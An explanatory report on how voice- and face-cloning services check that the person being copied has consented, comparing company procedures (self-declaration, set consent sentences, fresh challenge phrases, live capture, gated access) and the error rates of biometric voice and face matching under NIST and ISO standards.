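# Verifying Consent Before AI Copies a Real Person's Voice or Face

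## What a consent check has to establish

Voice cloning is the making of new speech in a real person's voice, usually by a model that works from a short sample of that person talking. Related systems use photographs or video to produce a face that moves and speaks. A voice, face or moving likeness made in these ways is a clone. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, describes a welcome use in its proposal *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), which is to let people who have lost the ability to speak talk in their own voice again. Clones are also used for fraud. Scammers have used cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. The difference between welcome and fraudulent clones is largely whether the person agreed to the copying. A consent check is any step a company takes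 to seek evidence of that agreement before it makes or uses a clone. Consumer Reports found that four of the six companies it assessed failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

In an ordinary request, an audiobook publisher might send OpenAI a forty-second recording of a narrator whose voice it wants to copy for its next title. OpenAI makes voices from recordings for customers it has approved. The narrator is the subject, the publisher is the requester, OpenAI is the service, and the recording is the source material. The requester and subject can be the same person, as when people clone their own voice or face, but here they are different, and the service has never met the narrator.

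The weakest check is to ask the publisher, who ticks a box or types a line saying that the subject agrees. This is a self-declaration, and nothing backs it up. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, acknowledges that a self-declaration is the only safeguard against misuse of the system's instant clones. OpenAI asks for a second recording, in the same voice as the sample, in which the speaker reads a fixed sentence agreeing to the creation of a synthetic voice model. This is a consent statement, meaning words that the subject speaks or records to say that they agree.

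Say the publisher sends that recording too, and the voices match. It is tempting to conclude that the narrator agrees. But "the subject agrees" packs together five questions:

1. Is the person taking the check the person in the source material?
2. Is that person present now?
3. Is the recording of them genuine?
4. Do they agree to this particular use?
5. Does the agreement still hold when somebody uses the clone?

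A test of presence checks for a living person at the device, while a test of genuineness checks for evidence that a device captured the media at all. Someone who holds a photograph up to a phone or plays an old recording into its microphone is making a presentation attack. The device works properly, but what is in front of it is false. In an injection attack, someone inserts false media into the data stream, so no real camera or microphone captures it.

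### Identity, presence and agreement

Services usually answer the question about the source material with a biometric comparison, an automated score of how alike two samples of a face or voice are, and accept scores above some threshold. A high score is evidence that the same person is in both samples, but not of what that person wants. A recording of the narrator refusing the publisher's request would match the source material just as well as one of the narrator granting it.

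*Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, Speechify's guide to a change it made in September 2026, separates the two matters in practice. The speaker now reads aloud a phrase that Speechify issues, and either the words or the voice can fail on its own. The requester gets one error if the words are wrong and a different one if the words are right but the voice doesn't match the sample.

A signed form has the opposite weakness, because it shows that somebody agreed but not that the voice in the recording is theirs. Before the change, Speechify accepted a full name and an email address as proof of consent, which amounts to a signed form. The US standards agency NIST calls such unchecked details a "claimed identity", which its *Glossary* defines as an applicant's declaration of "unvalidated and unverified personal attributes".

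Hugging Face has proposed a design that nearly settles whether the person consenting is the person being copied. The speaker reads a newly written sentence that names the cloning model and grants permission, and the system builds the clone from that same recording. The question returns if a developer lets the consent cover other files, which the proposal also allows. Neither version guarantees that the recording is real speech. Hugging Face recommends recording straight from a microphone but acknowledges that the design is not foolproof, because a different speech model could produce the sentence.

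Presence is the easiest of the five to mistake for agreement, perhaps because the test for it is usually called "liveness", which suggests a willing participant. In ISO/IEC 30107-1, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) defines liveness detection as a way to determine whether a sample comes from a living subject present at the point of capture. Liveness detection is one part of presentation attack detection (PAD), the automated sorting of honest presentations from attacks, and ISO notes that PAD "cannot infer the biometric capture subject's intent". A narrator who believes the session is a sound check can be alive, present and correctly matched without having agreed to be copied.

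Consent does not require presence either. A narrator could have given valid consent by letter months earlier. The service asks for presence because old recordings of most people exist, and a live session makes it harder for someone else to pass those recordings off as a new answer.

A comparison score and a liveness result are meaningful only if the data is genuine, meaning it came from the device that supposedly captured it. Genuine data doesn't establish either result, however. For example, a real microphone can faithfully record the wrong person. The ISO series considers attacks on a properly operating sensor, but does not address replacement of the sensor or protection of the channel behind it.

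*Web Authentication* (2026), the W3C standard behind passkeys, draws the same distinctions. A test of user presence can be a touch on a device, while user verification takes something like a PIN or a fingerprint. User consent means that "the user agrees with what they are being asked", which includes having read and understood the prompt. In practice, the standard lets a gesture, such as the touch, stand for consent. Inferring consent from a gesture seems tolerable when the prompt is about signing in to a website, but it is a much bigger leap when the prompt is about what software may say in someone's voice for years.

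### Agreement to what, and until when

In a New York lawsuit, a voice actor agreed to one use of his recordings and allegedly got another. According to the allegations in a July opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), an anonymous client on the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired Paul Lehrman in May 2020 and promised that the recordings were for "research purposes only". The client turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs. Lehrman and a second actor, Linnea Sage, say that Lovo trained its generator on their recordings and marketed clones of their voices.

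The judge let the claims for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity go ahead, and dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Lovo later filed for bankruptcy, and the judge paused the case in May 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports, so the allegations remain unproven. If they are true, a check on match, presence and genuineness would have found nothing wrong, because the actors were real, they were the people in the source material, and they had agreed to be recorded, though for a different use.

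Licences on existing recordings raise a milder version of the problem. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), which uses voices cloned from published speech collections, notes that the collections' licences do not necessarily mean that the speakers consented to having new sentences generated in their voices. Because the researchers had not asked the speakers, they restricted the synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research.

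*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) examines how fine the distinctions between uses can get. Its worked example follows terms that the musician Grimes set in a pilot partnership. A user asks a music generator for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. Grimes allows the voice to be used with material the user has written and recorded, but not with someone else's song, so the system should refuse. A service that had stored only the fact that Grimes consented would have wrongly allowed the request.

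By that measure, the audiobook publisher's evidence is weak. OpenAI's sentence covers creating a voice model but not how the model will be used, so it does not distinguish the agreed title from a sequel or an advertisement. The narrator's contract with the publisher may do so, but the check does not include the contract.

Time also matters, because the check happens once but the clone can be used for as long as somebody keeps it. Hutiri and colleagues treat consent as something a person can limit to a period, change or withdraw, so they would have a system look it up each time a user asks for an output. This requires a consent record, which stores who agreed, to what use, for how long, and whether they have since withdrawn.

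The people who operate a clone can change, as can the terms. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026), a researcher at the US National Security Agency, studies how to tell whether the person speaking through a synthetic voice, for instance on a video call, is authorised to use it. Gerstner found no existing dataset for the task and made one. Even a flawless consent check when the clone was created would not help here, because it cannot show who is using the clone now.

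### When a legal name matters

None of the five questions is about the subject's name. For the narrator, that is mostly fine, because if the voice that agrees is the voice in the sample, the person with the most direct interest has consented, and a passport would add little. OpenAI's sentence contains no name. The log-in standard works similarly. W3C notes that repeated user verification indicates that the same user came back each time, but doesn't concretely identify that user, and that several people may share one device.

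There are reasons to prefer a check that doesn't require a legal name, where it suffices. Many performers work under a pseudonym, which NIST defines as "a name other than a legal name", and they can consent under it. Proving a legal name also means collecting a good deal of personal data. Leaving out the name does not make a clone harmless to its subject, since, as *HEAR Who Said What* points out, a recognisable voice can itself convey identity. The match between the consenting voice and the copied voice protects the narrator, whatever label the service files it under.

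OpenAI does not allow children's voices, so a consent check may also need to establish the speaker's age. Matching two recordings does not do this, but a service can learn that someone is over 18 without learning their name or even their birthday. NIST calls such a fact a derived attribute value.

A consent check needs the person's name when permission comes from a document rather than spoken consent. A licence from an agency, a record label or an estate refers to a person by name, so the service has to connect that name to the voice or face in the source material. Otherwise it may hold a valid contract for one person and a recording of another. Rights can also change hands, for example after a death, so that someone other than the subject has to consent. Comparing voices then can't show whether the right party has agreed.

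A service also needs to know who the subject is when that person is a public figure. A request for Grimes's voice names the subject, so the service must know whose terms to apply. To refuse imitations of politicians or give them extra scrutiny, it must know that the voice belongs to a politician. The developers in *Alania-2* admit they have no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. Microsoft asks speakers to include their first and last name, and the name of the company that will use the recordings, in the consent statement. This is a better record than OpenAI's sentence, which includes no name, but the speaker's identity is still unverified until somebody checks it.

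### Two families of standards

Two existing bodies of standards cover parts of the consent check. One covers identity proofing, which establishes that people are who they claim to be. The main US text is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a volume of NIST's SP 800-63 series. It divides the process into resolution, which singles out one real individual; validation, which confirms that the documents and details are authentic; and verification, which confirms that the documents belong to the applicant. It requires a government identifier, such as a passport number, recommends collecting name, date of birth and an address, and grades the result into three assurance levels.

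The other family concerns attacks on biometric systems. ISO/IEC 30107-1 defines the terms for presentation attacks, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) explains how to test detectors and report the results. The families overlap somewhat because the July 2025 revision of the NIST guidelines added controls against injection attacks and forged media.

Both were written for accounts and access, and neither covers whether the person has agreed. Temoshok and colleagues define identity proofing as establishing a relationship between someone accessing online services and a real-life person. Their "subject" is the person using the service, whereas the subject of a clone may not be present when it is requested. A person who opens a bank account wants the account, so applying is decent evidence of agreement, and the main fraud risk is a stranger applying in their place. A request for a clone shows that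 the requester wants it, but not whether the subject does.

The closest thing to agreement in the access standards is what NIST calls authentication intent, which a user can show by pressing a button. It is meant to stop malware from logging in unnoticed. Temoshok and colleagues state that their guidelines are not meant to constrain standards for other purposes and do not cover decisions about who is entitled to a service. A cloning service can borrow tested methods for checking match, presence and, more recently, genuineness. It has only proposals for checking that consent covers a particular use and has not been withdrawn. One is the consent registry of Hutiri and colleagues, who acknowledge that nobody has yet established how accurately a system could verify such conditions.

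## How services ask for proof of consent

Companies that clone voices and faces publish customer instructions, so outsiders can compare what each one collects and checks. At the end of 2026, the checks ranged from a ticked box to a live video in which the subject reads out a code. Most of these checks are better at establishing who is speaking than what that person has agreed to.

### Taking the requester's word

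Services still use self-declaration mainly for "instant" clones, which a system makes in seconds from a short sample, without further training. The Turkish service in *Alania-2* needs 3 to 30 seconds of speech to make one. It stores the requester's declaration with the voice but receives nothing from the subject, so all five questions remain unanswered.

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, gives conflicting descriptions of how it checks consent for instant clones. Its *Voice cloning* page says every clone goes through a voice verification step. In its step-by-step guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, the customer uploads or records audio, names the clone, confirms having "the right and consent" to make it, and saves it. The company's own product comparison, Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*, lists only "consent confirmation" for instant clones. The last two descriptions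 are more detailed and agree with each other, so ElevenLabs probably still relies on the customer's word for instant clones.

Both companies do more checks for "professional" clones, which they make by adjusting a model to one voice. The *Alania-2* developers justify the extra checks by how closely a professional clone reproduces its subject. In their tests, professional clones scored about 0.77 on similarity to the speaker, compared with about 0.65 for instant clones of the same people, where 1 is a perfect match.

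Instant clones get the lighter check, but a stranger could misuse them more easily because the source material is easier to get. ElevenLabs requires at least ten seconds of speech for an instant clone, and anyone who has posted a video has probably published that much. A professional clone needs at least half an hour of clean recordings, which is harder to collect without the subject's help unless the subject narrates audiobooks. Limebear calls even the instant version a "convincing likeness". The *Alania-2* developers plan to add live verification to instant clones.

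On 23 September 2026, Speechify stopped accepting self-declaration, in the form of a typed name and email address, for all customers at once. The company normally gives 12 months' notice of such a change, but it shortened the period because it regards cloning without checking the speaker's agreement as "a safety liability". Voices that customers had already cloned still work, and a typed name and email address are still the only evidence of consent for them.

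### One sentence for everyone

A stricter method is to have the subject record a sentence that the service has written. To clone the audiobook narrator's voice with OpenAI, the publisher sends a voice sample of up to 60 seconds and a separate recording that contains only a set phrase, beginning "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". OpenAI publishes the phrase in 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from it.

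The publisher also attaches a label, such as a person's name. According to OpenAI's *Create voice consent*, the technical reference for this step, the label can be any text the publisher types, so it doesn't prove who the speaker is. OpenAI gives the recording an identifier, which the publisher includes when it requests the voice. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker in the consent recording doesn't match the speaker in the voice sample. The publisher can use the consent recording only within its own project, but can reuse it there for several attempts at the same actor's voice.

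Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* uses almost the same sentence, with Google's name in place of OpenAI's, and the customer cannot change the wording. The customer records the sentence and up to ten seconds of reference speech in the same surroundings and saves them as files. Unusually, Google Cloud returns the clone as a "voice cloning key", a string of text that encodes the voice, which the customer keeps and sends with each request. Several devices can use one key at the same time. If the narrator later changes their mind, deleting a file at Google might not be enough.

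Microsoft uses the same consent statement for its personal voice and professional voice products. The speaker gives their first and last name, names the company, and says they are "aware" that it will use recordings of them "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The customer types in the speaker's name and the company's name, which must match the recording, and Microsoft uses the statement to verify that the same person is speaking in the training audio. For a professional voice, Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* also asks for the same recording settings, environment and speaking style as in the training data, so the narrator would probably read the statement during the same studio session.

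The difference in wording matters a little. OpenAI's and Google's speakers say that they consent, while Microsoft's say that they are aware, which Microsoft treats as explicit consent even though a person can be aware of something and object to it. However, Microsoft's statement covers using the voice as well as creating it, and it names the company that will do so, so a rival publisher could not present the narrator's statement as its own. Like OpenAI's, it does not specify the particular use.

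A service that compares the voices has some evidence that the right person is speaking, but almost none about when the recording was made. Every subject reads the same words for every request, so a two-year-old recording would pass as easily as a new one. The publisher could have kept it from an earlier title, perhaps in good faith, and the narrator might not know that a new clone exists. The service also cannot tell from the file alone whether a living person was at the microphone or whether the recording is real speech.

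Services have good reasons to accept a recording of a set sentence. The sentence is easy to translate, a lawyer can approve it once, and the narrator can record it in a studio without involving the service. Anybody can also understand the recording years later.

### A sentence written for the occasion

A fresh challenge is a phrase that the service issues when a particular request arrives. If nobody could have predicted the phrase, a recording that contains it must have been made after the service issued it, which also ties the recording to that request.

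To use Speechify, the publisher's software requests a challenge and supplies the narrator's full name. Speechify returns a phrase that works once, only for that customer, and only for a short time, so it advises requesting the phrase when the narrator is ready to record. The narrator reads it aloud, and the publisher sends the recording together with the voice sample. Speechify transcribes the recording, then compares the words with the phrase it issued and the voice with the sample. According to its *Voice cloning consent*, Speechify keeps the recording as evidence for the voice, along with the full name. That name has the same weakness as OpenAI's label because the publisher typed it.

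For a professional clone in *Alania-2*, the speaker must read a random Turkish sentence in a web browser. The service draws the sentence from about three million combinations, and it expires after 15 minutes. If all the combinations are equally likely, a recording of an earlier sentence has about a one in three million chance of matching a new one. A speech recogniser must recognise the sentence, and the voice must match the uploaded recordings. In one live test the system rejected a different speaker within three seconds, but a single trial shows only that the check was running.

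Synthetic speech remains a weakness, as Hugging Face acknowledges about its own design. The *Alania-2* service prevents one version of the problem by refusing to synthesise any sentence that is currently pending as a challenge, but this doesn't stop someone from using another company's voice model.

A fresh phrase can also have nothing to do with consent. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has the speaker read a passphrase. *Custom Voices*, xAI's announcement of the feature, gives the example "My voice is my key". *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio*, an xAI product page from August 2026, shows a string of unrelated words that starts with "lantern" and "river". xAI describes the reading as confirming "intent and presence". It is decent evidence of presence, but a person who reads out a list of nouns has not said anything about being copied. The speaker may see an explanation on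 screen, but the recording, which a court or the subject would have to rely on later, does not include it.

Speechify has the same problem if its phrases don't mention cloning, and its guide includes no example phrase. Hugging Face's design avoids the problem because each new sentence grants permission. This design seems clearly better than a stock sentence or random words, and it takes the speaker a few extra seconds.

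### Live capture and uploaded files

A service can also choose whether to accept an uploaded recording or capture one live. A service that accepts an upload does not know the file's history. In live capture, the service's own web page or app turns on the microphone or camera and makes the recording. Hugging Face prefers live capture as a guard against older recordings that someone has manipulated.

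Services' consent checks use a fresh phrase, live capture, both or neither. OpenAI accepts a recording of a set sentence as a file. Microsoft's personal voice also uses a set sentence, but the customer can either upload the recording or make it on Microsoft's site. Speechify issues a fresh phrase, which the customer records and sends as a file. The *Alania-2* service uses a fresh sentence and its own browser recorder.

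If a service could use only one, a fresh phrase looks more valuable than live capture. When the sentence never changes, a requester can play an old recording of it during live capture, which is a presentation attack. An uploaded recording of a fresh phrase at least had to be made after the request. Adding live capture helps because an upload gives the requester time to edit or generate the audio before the service receives it. Live capture reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since the service still has to trust what the requester's device sends.

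Microsoft lets the requester upload a recording or make one live. When a service offers a choice like this, its check is only as strong as the weaker option.

xAI's requirements depend on how the customer accesses the service. Its announcement describes two stages for every custom voice. Software transcribes a spoken passphrase in real time, then the system compares the speaker's voice with the voice in the full recording. xAI says this means "You can't clone a voice from a pre-existing recording", but its product page invites customers to upload a short recording, which must already exist. Most likely, customers can upload an old recording of themselves, and an upload of somebody else fails when the voices don't match.

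xAI's two-stage check appears to apply only to voices that people make on its website. Customers on its Enterprise plan can also create voices through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. As of May 2026, the API required only an audio file, and its list of fields had no place for a passphrase or a consent recording. xAI may vet these customers in some other way.

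ElevenLabs' rule for professional clones is stricter than that of any other service covered here. Its *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* rules out cloning another person's voice, even with that person's consent. If a publisher wanted to use a narrator's voice, the narrator would have to open an account, make and verify the clone, and then share it with the publisher through a private link. The person requesting the clone is therefore the person whose voice is copied, and the clone stays in the narrator's account.

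To verify, the narrator reads a few lines into a microphone, and ElevenLabs compares them with the longer samples. A narrator who uses up the allowed attempts must wait 24 hours or ask support staff to clear the failures, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?* The company advises speakers to match the style and sound of the training audio. Customers who use the API submit the reading as an audio file, according to ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha*, so the reading is captured live only if the customer's software does that.

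ElevenLabs acknowledges that passing the step shows the requester was there and took part, but doesn't prove whose voice is in the recording.

### Consent on camera

Services that make avatars, which are moving likenesses that speak a script, usually ask for a video. The video lets them compare the subject's face as well as their voice, and lets a reviewer see some of the subject's behavior.

HeyGen, an avatar company, requires customers who want a video-based avatar to upload footage of the subject and then a consent video of under 30 seconds. According to HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video*, the subject must read a provided text exactly, and the text sometimes includes a code. Most customers have to record the video live, by webcam or phone. If the avatar is of someone else, that person can scan a QR code and record remotely, so a live check can work even when publisher and narrator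 are in different cities. HeyGen also wants the consent video at the same time as the footage, so an old one should not be accepted. It tells customers not to submit a recording of a screen playing the statement.

HeyGen then compares the face in the consent video with the face in the footage. Its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024, last updated May 2026) describes the comparison as automated, with human review on request. HeyGen deletes the measurements from this check, typically within minutes. Andreev, Gusev, Narayan and colleagues (2026) state in *HeyGen Voice* that the platform requires verified consent from the person whose voice it clones, but they do not describe how the verification works.

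D-ID, a competitor, combines nearly all the measures above. According to its *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar*, D-ID does not allow uploads. The subject records on a webcam, reading a script that includes a changing passcode. D-ID transcribes the speech and checks it against the script, matches the face to the one in the avatar footage, and uses another company's tool to compare the voices.

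D-ID then saves the consent to the customer's account and lets the customer reuse it for later avatars. The passcode shows that the subject was speaking at about the time of the first request, but if the customer makes another avatar a year later, D-ID knows only that the subject agreed a year earlier. OpenAI's reusable recordings have the same weakness.

Synthesia assesses whether the subject seems willing, which the automated checks don't attempt. Under its *Photo avatars content moderation*, it may reject a consent video if the person "appears confused, coerced, or uncertain", if the video stops before the statement is complete, or if another person's appearance or speech creates uncertainty. It also treats an attempt to copy a public figure, celebrity or executive as a warning sign. Of the procedures here, this review is the most direct attempt to find out whether the subject agrees.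 But it must be hard to tell a nervous speaker from a coerced one in a short clip, and a calm speaker who has misunderstood the arrangement would pass.

To create an avatar on YouTube, a user records their face and voice on a phone in a "live selfie" and follows prompts to perform an action. YouTube makes the avatar from this recording, so there is no separate footage to check it against. The user must be at least 18 and own the channel, and only that user can make original videos with the avatar.

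This arrangement avoids many of the problems of scope and time, because each new video is the subject's own request, and a subject who changes their mind can stop making videos and delete the avatar. Other people can still remix a published clip unless the owner opts out, and deleting the avatar does not delete existing videos. The arrangement works only if the right person made the selfie. YouTube tells the account owner to record it personally, but that instruction does not involve comparing the selfie with anything to confirm who made it. The arrangement also does not help the audiobook publisher, who wants to use somebody else's voice.

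### Limits on who may apply

Some services approve customers before letting them clone anyone, a practice known as gated access. Microsoft is the clearest example. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) describes the process for its speech model MAI-Voice-2. The customer applies for a limited access review, can use the cloning interface once Microsoft approves, and then supplies the subject's consent recording with a voice clip of 5 to 60 seconds. Customers who create a professional voice through Speech Studio, one of Microsoft's web tools, also describe what they will use the voice for, and the description must be consistent with their application. Services rarely ask about the particular use, and here the customer describes it but the subject's consent statement doesn't include it.

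OpenAI limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers, who apply through its sales team, and allows each organisation up to 20 such voices. Anyone who uses OpenAI's API can create voices from a written description, up to 100 per organisation. These voices need no consent recording, and OpenAI relies on a rule against asking for an imitation of a named person. Google Cloud also restricts cloning to customers who request access, according to its *Voice cloning*, as of August 2026.

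Other limits depend on the customer's plan or location. Speechify offers cloning only on paid plans, and ElevenLabs offers professional clones only on its Creator plan and above. In May 2026, xAI offered custom voices only in the United States, excluding Illinois. xAI gave no reason for the exception, though Illinois has a biometric privacy law that covers voiceprints.

A gate checks the requester. It keeps out people with no plausible business reason, limits the scale of abuse, and gives the service a known customer to pursue if something goes wrong. But passing it does not show that the narrator agreed. A respectable publisher may hold years of the narrator's recordings and be mistaken, or careless, about what the contract allows. The voice actors in the New York lawsuit allege that an established company misused recordings it had paid for.

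Gating works best on top of a check on the subject, as at Microsoft and OpenAI. At HeyGen and xAI, it seems to partly replace that check. HeyGen lets only Enterprise customers upload the consent statement as a file, and HeyGen's *Video Avatars API* has them prepare both the footage and the statement as files. xAI likewise lets Enterprise customers create a voice from an audio file alone. There is a reasonable case for this, since a large company signs a contract and may film its presenters in a studio, away from HeyGen's recorder. But a contract between the service and the requester mostly helps after the harm is done, and the subject isn't a party to it.

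The table gives each procedure as of the date shown. Several of the companies do not date their help pages. None of the procedures includes asking the subject for consent again when someone uses the clone, though YouTube's users operate clones of themselves.

| Service and type of clone | Date | What the subject supplies | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alania-2*, instant | October 2026 | Nothing | Nothing beyond the requester's declaration |
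| ElevenLabs, instant | November 2026 | Nothing | Probably nothing beyond the requester's declaration |
| xAI, Enterprise API | May 2026 | Nothing | No consent item among the required fields |
| Google Cloud, instant custom voice | August 2026 | Set sentence, as a file | Use of the set wording |
| OpenAI, custom voice from a recording | Undated | Set sentence, as a file | Wording; voice against sample |
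| Microsoft, professional voice | 2026 | Set sentence with names, as a file | Names; voice against training audio |
| Microsoft, personal voice | 2026 | Set sentence with names, as a file or recorded on Microsoft's site | Names; voice against training audio |
| Speechify | September 2026 | Single-use phrase, which the customer records and sends as a file | Wording; voice against sample |
| ElevenLabs, professional | November 2026 | Verification lines, by microphone or as a file through the API | Voice against samples |
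| xAI, website | August 2026 | Passphrase, read live | Wording; voice against full recording |
| *Alania-2*, professional | October 2026 | Random sentence, read live in a browser | Wording; voice against uploaded recordings |
| HeyGen, video avatar | May 2026 | Set text, sometimes with a code, on live video; Enterprise customers may upload | Face against footage |
| D-ID, avatar | Undated | Script with a changing passcode, on live webcam video | Wording; face and voice against footage |
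| Synthesia, photo avatar | Undated | Consent video | Whether consent is complete and seems willing; signs of impersonation |
| YouTube, avatar | Undated | Live recording of face and voice, with prompted actions | Age and channel ownership as conditions; the recording is itself the source material |

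## Comparing the person with the voice or face to be copied

When the audiobook publisher sends OpenAI the narrator's voice sample and consent recording, software has to check whether the same person speaks in both. If it wrongly matches two different speakers, a stranger can consent on the narrator's behalf, however carefully OpenAI has worded the consent statement. Most services have to compare two separate pieces of media in this way, but Hugging Face's design avoids the comparison by building the clone from the consent recording itself.

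### From two recordings to a yes or no

The software compares two samples, which can be recordings of speech or images of a face. A neural network called an encoder turns each sample into a template, a list of numbers that describes the voice or face. Developers train the encoder to produce similar lists for samples of the same person and dissimilar lists for samples of different people. The software calculates a similarity score from the two templates. For voices this is often the cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and equals 1 when both arrows point in the same direction. If the score is above a threshold chosen in advance, the software accepts that the samples come from the same person.

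People sound different when they have a cold, and strangers sometimes sound alike, so some same-person pairs score lower than some different-person pairs. Wherever the threshold sits, the software will make some mistakes. Two fractions describe them:

- False match rate (FMR) = different-person pairs that the software accepts ÷ all different-person pairs
- False non-match rate (FNMR) = same-person pairs that the software rejects ÷ all same-person pairs

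Suppose a tester compares 100,000 different-person pairs and 1,000 same-person pairs. With the threshold at 0.60, the software accepts 50 of the different-person pairs and rejects 5 of the same-person pairs, so the false match rate (FMR) is 0.05% and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.70 might cut the false matches to 8 but increase the false non-matches to 30, for an FMR of 0.008% and an FNMR of 3%. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other, whereas a better encoder can lower both.

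According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, organisations usually choose a threshold that keeps the FMR low, because a person the software wrongly rejects can often try again or use another method. The narrator can record the sentence again, but retries also give a stranger more chances to pass. For log-ins, NIST allows five failures in a row, or ten if the system also detects presentation attacks, and then requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt.

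### The error limits for identity proofing

In the July 2025 guideline on identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and an FNMR of 1 in 100 or better. A system has to meet both limits at the same threshold, so neither setting in the example above would pass.

They also require that a system perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. In their examples, if the overall FNMR is 0.006, no group's can exceed 0.0075, and if the overall FMR is 0.0001, no group's can exceed 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. The threshold must be the same for everybody, so a company can't close a gap by loosening it for one group. Because the rule is relative, a very accurate system can break it. If the overall FMR were one in a million and one group's were one in 500,000, the system would fail, even though that group's rate was one-fiftieth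 of the basic limit.

The groups to consider include at least sex, age and skin tone, where these affect performance. Companies must also have independent bodies test their algorithms periodically, assess them in conditions close to real use, and publish the results. A cloning service has to do this only if it chooses to follow the guideline.

Temoshok and colleagues also require explicit consent, but only to collecting and using the biometric data. A narrator who agrees to have their voice measured has not agreed to have it copied, so a service that compares voices needs permission for both.

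The FMR measures how often a system wrongly matches people who aren't trying to fool it. NIST's log-in requirements refer to a "zero-effort impostor attempt", in which testers compare one person's ordinary sample with someone else's. A publisher faking the narrator's consent is unlikely to pick someone at random to read in the narrator's place.

Tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) suggest how much demographic similarity matters when systems compare faces. DHS had 16 commercial systems compare selfies with the photographs on identity documents. The median system's false match rate (FMR) was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the real holder, and only seven systems kept the FMR for such impostors to an acceptable level, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. One vendor, Shufti,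 says its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons with demographically similar impostors, or 1 in 5,000. That is twice the NIST limit, although the system's overall FMR was under the limit and it was one of only five to meet all of DHS's goals.

Those impostors only resembled the people they were compared with. The FMR is even less informative about someone who plays an old recording or submits a synthetic voice, so NIST measures such attacks separately, with the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR).

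### The ban on voice comparison at log-in

NIST treats voice differently from faces and fingerprints. SP 800-63B-4, the volume of its guidelines on authentication (checking that a returning user is the person who holds the account), includes the rule "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The rule appears in a passage on presentation attacks, right after a requirement that face systems detect them. NIST gives no reason there, but the position suggests that it was more worried about recorded and synthetic voices than about honest people who sound alike.

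While NIST was drafting the guidelines, two civil liberties groups, EPIC and the ACLU (2023), urged it to discourage agencies from using voiceprints. They argued that generative AI was making voices easy to imitate, and cited a journalist who used an AI-generated voice to get into his own bank account.

Despite its broad wording, the ban applies only to authentication under that one volume. In the volume on identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues list voice patterns among the biometrics and do not repeat the ban. NIST wrote the guidelines mainly for federal agencies, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. A voice-cloning service that compares two recordings is therefore not breaking a NIST rule.

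A consent check is arguably also a different job from a log-in check. At log-in, the software compares a new sample with a voice that the account holder enrolled earlier, and the account opens if they match. In a consent check, the requester often supplies both recordings, and the software only has to determine whether the same person speaks in both. A bank can replace a voiceprint with a passkey, but a passkey can't show whose voice is on a recording. If the source material is only audio, comparing voices is the most direct test available.

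However, the consent check has the same weakness to imitation, and the problem is probably worse here because anyone who asks a service to clone a stranger already has recordings of that person to use as source material, while someone trying to break into a bank account may not. The comparison is still worth keeping because a clear mismatch is a good reason to refuse the request, but a match is a weak reason to grant it unless the service has other evidence that the consent recording is live and genuine.

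### How well software recognises speakers

Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the value of the FMR and FNMR at the threshold where the two are equal. A system with an EER above 1% cannot meet both NIST limits for identity proofing, because raising the threshold to lower its FMR to 0.01% can't reduce an FNMR that is already above 1%.

The best published equal error rates (EERs) are far below 1%. A system based on the speech model w2v-BERT 2.0 reached 0.14% on VoxCeleb, a standard test that uses English speech from public media. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested how well 18 publicly available models perform elsewhere, using more than nine million comparisons grouped into 11 kinds of condition. The best model, also from the w2v-BERT 2.0 family, had an average EER of 9.96%.

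Different genres of speech were hardest, with EERs of around 26–27% even for the strongest models. Accents and dialects came next, at around 20–22%. NIST's list of demographic groups does not include accent, so a voice system could do well on every listed group and still work badly for people with a particular accent. Very short clips were also hard. Averaged over all 18 models, the EER fell from 31.2% at half a second to 4.7% at three seconds on one set of VoxCeleb clips, but only from 36.1% to 15.6% on Chinese recordings.

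Shangguan and colleagues did not tune the models or normalise the scores, so a company that adapts its system to its own recordings would probably do better. Still, the results help explain why several services want the consent recording to match the source material in sound, surroundings or speaking style. A narrator who performs a thriller in a studio and then reads a consent sentence into a phone changes both style and device. A consent recording from the original studio session is the easiest to match, but one made later, when the request arrives, is the best evidence of current agreement.

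A person's voice can also change. Two widely used encoders, from the SpeechBrain and NeMo toolkits, had equal error rates of 0.80% and 0.92% on VoxCeleb. *Speech After Gender* (2024) reports rates of 29.00% and 21.52% for them on recordings of speakers who vary the texture of their voices. Someone whose voice has changed since the source material was recorded may fail the comparison despite consenting to the copy, and someone who has lost the ability to speak cannot provide new speech to compare.

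### People who sound alike

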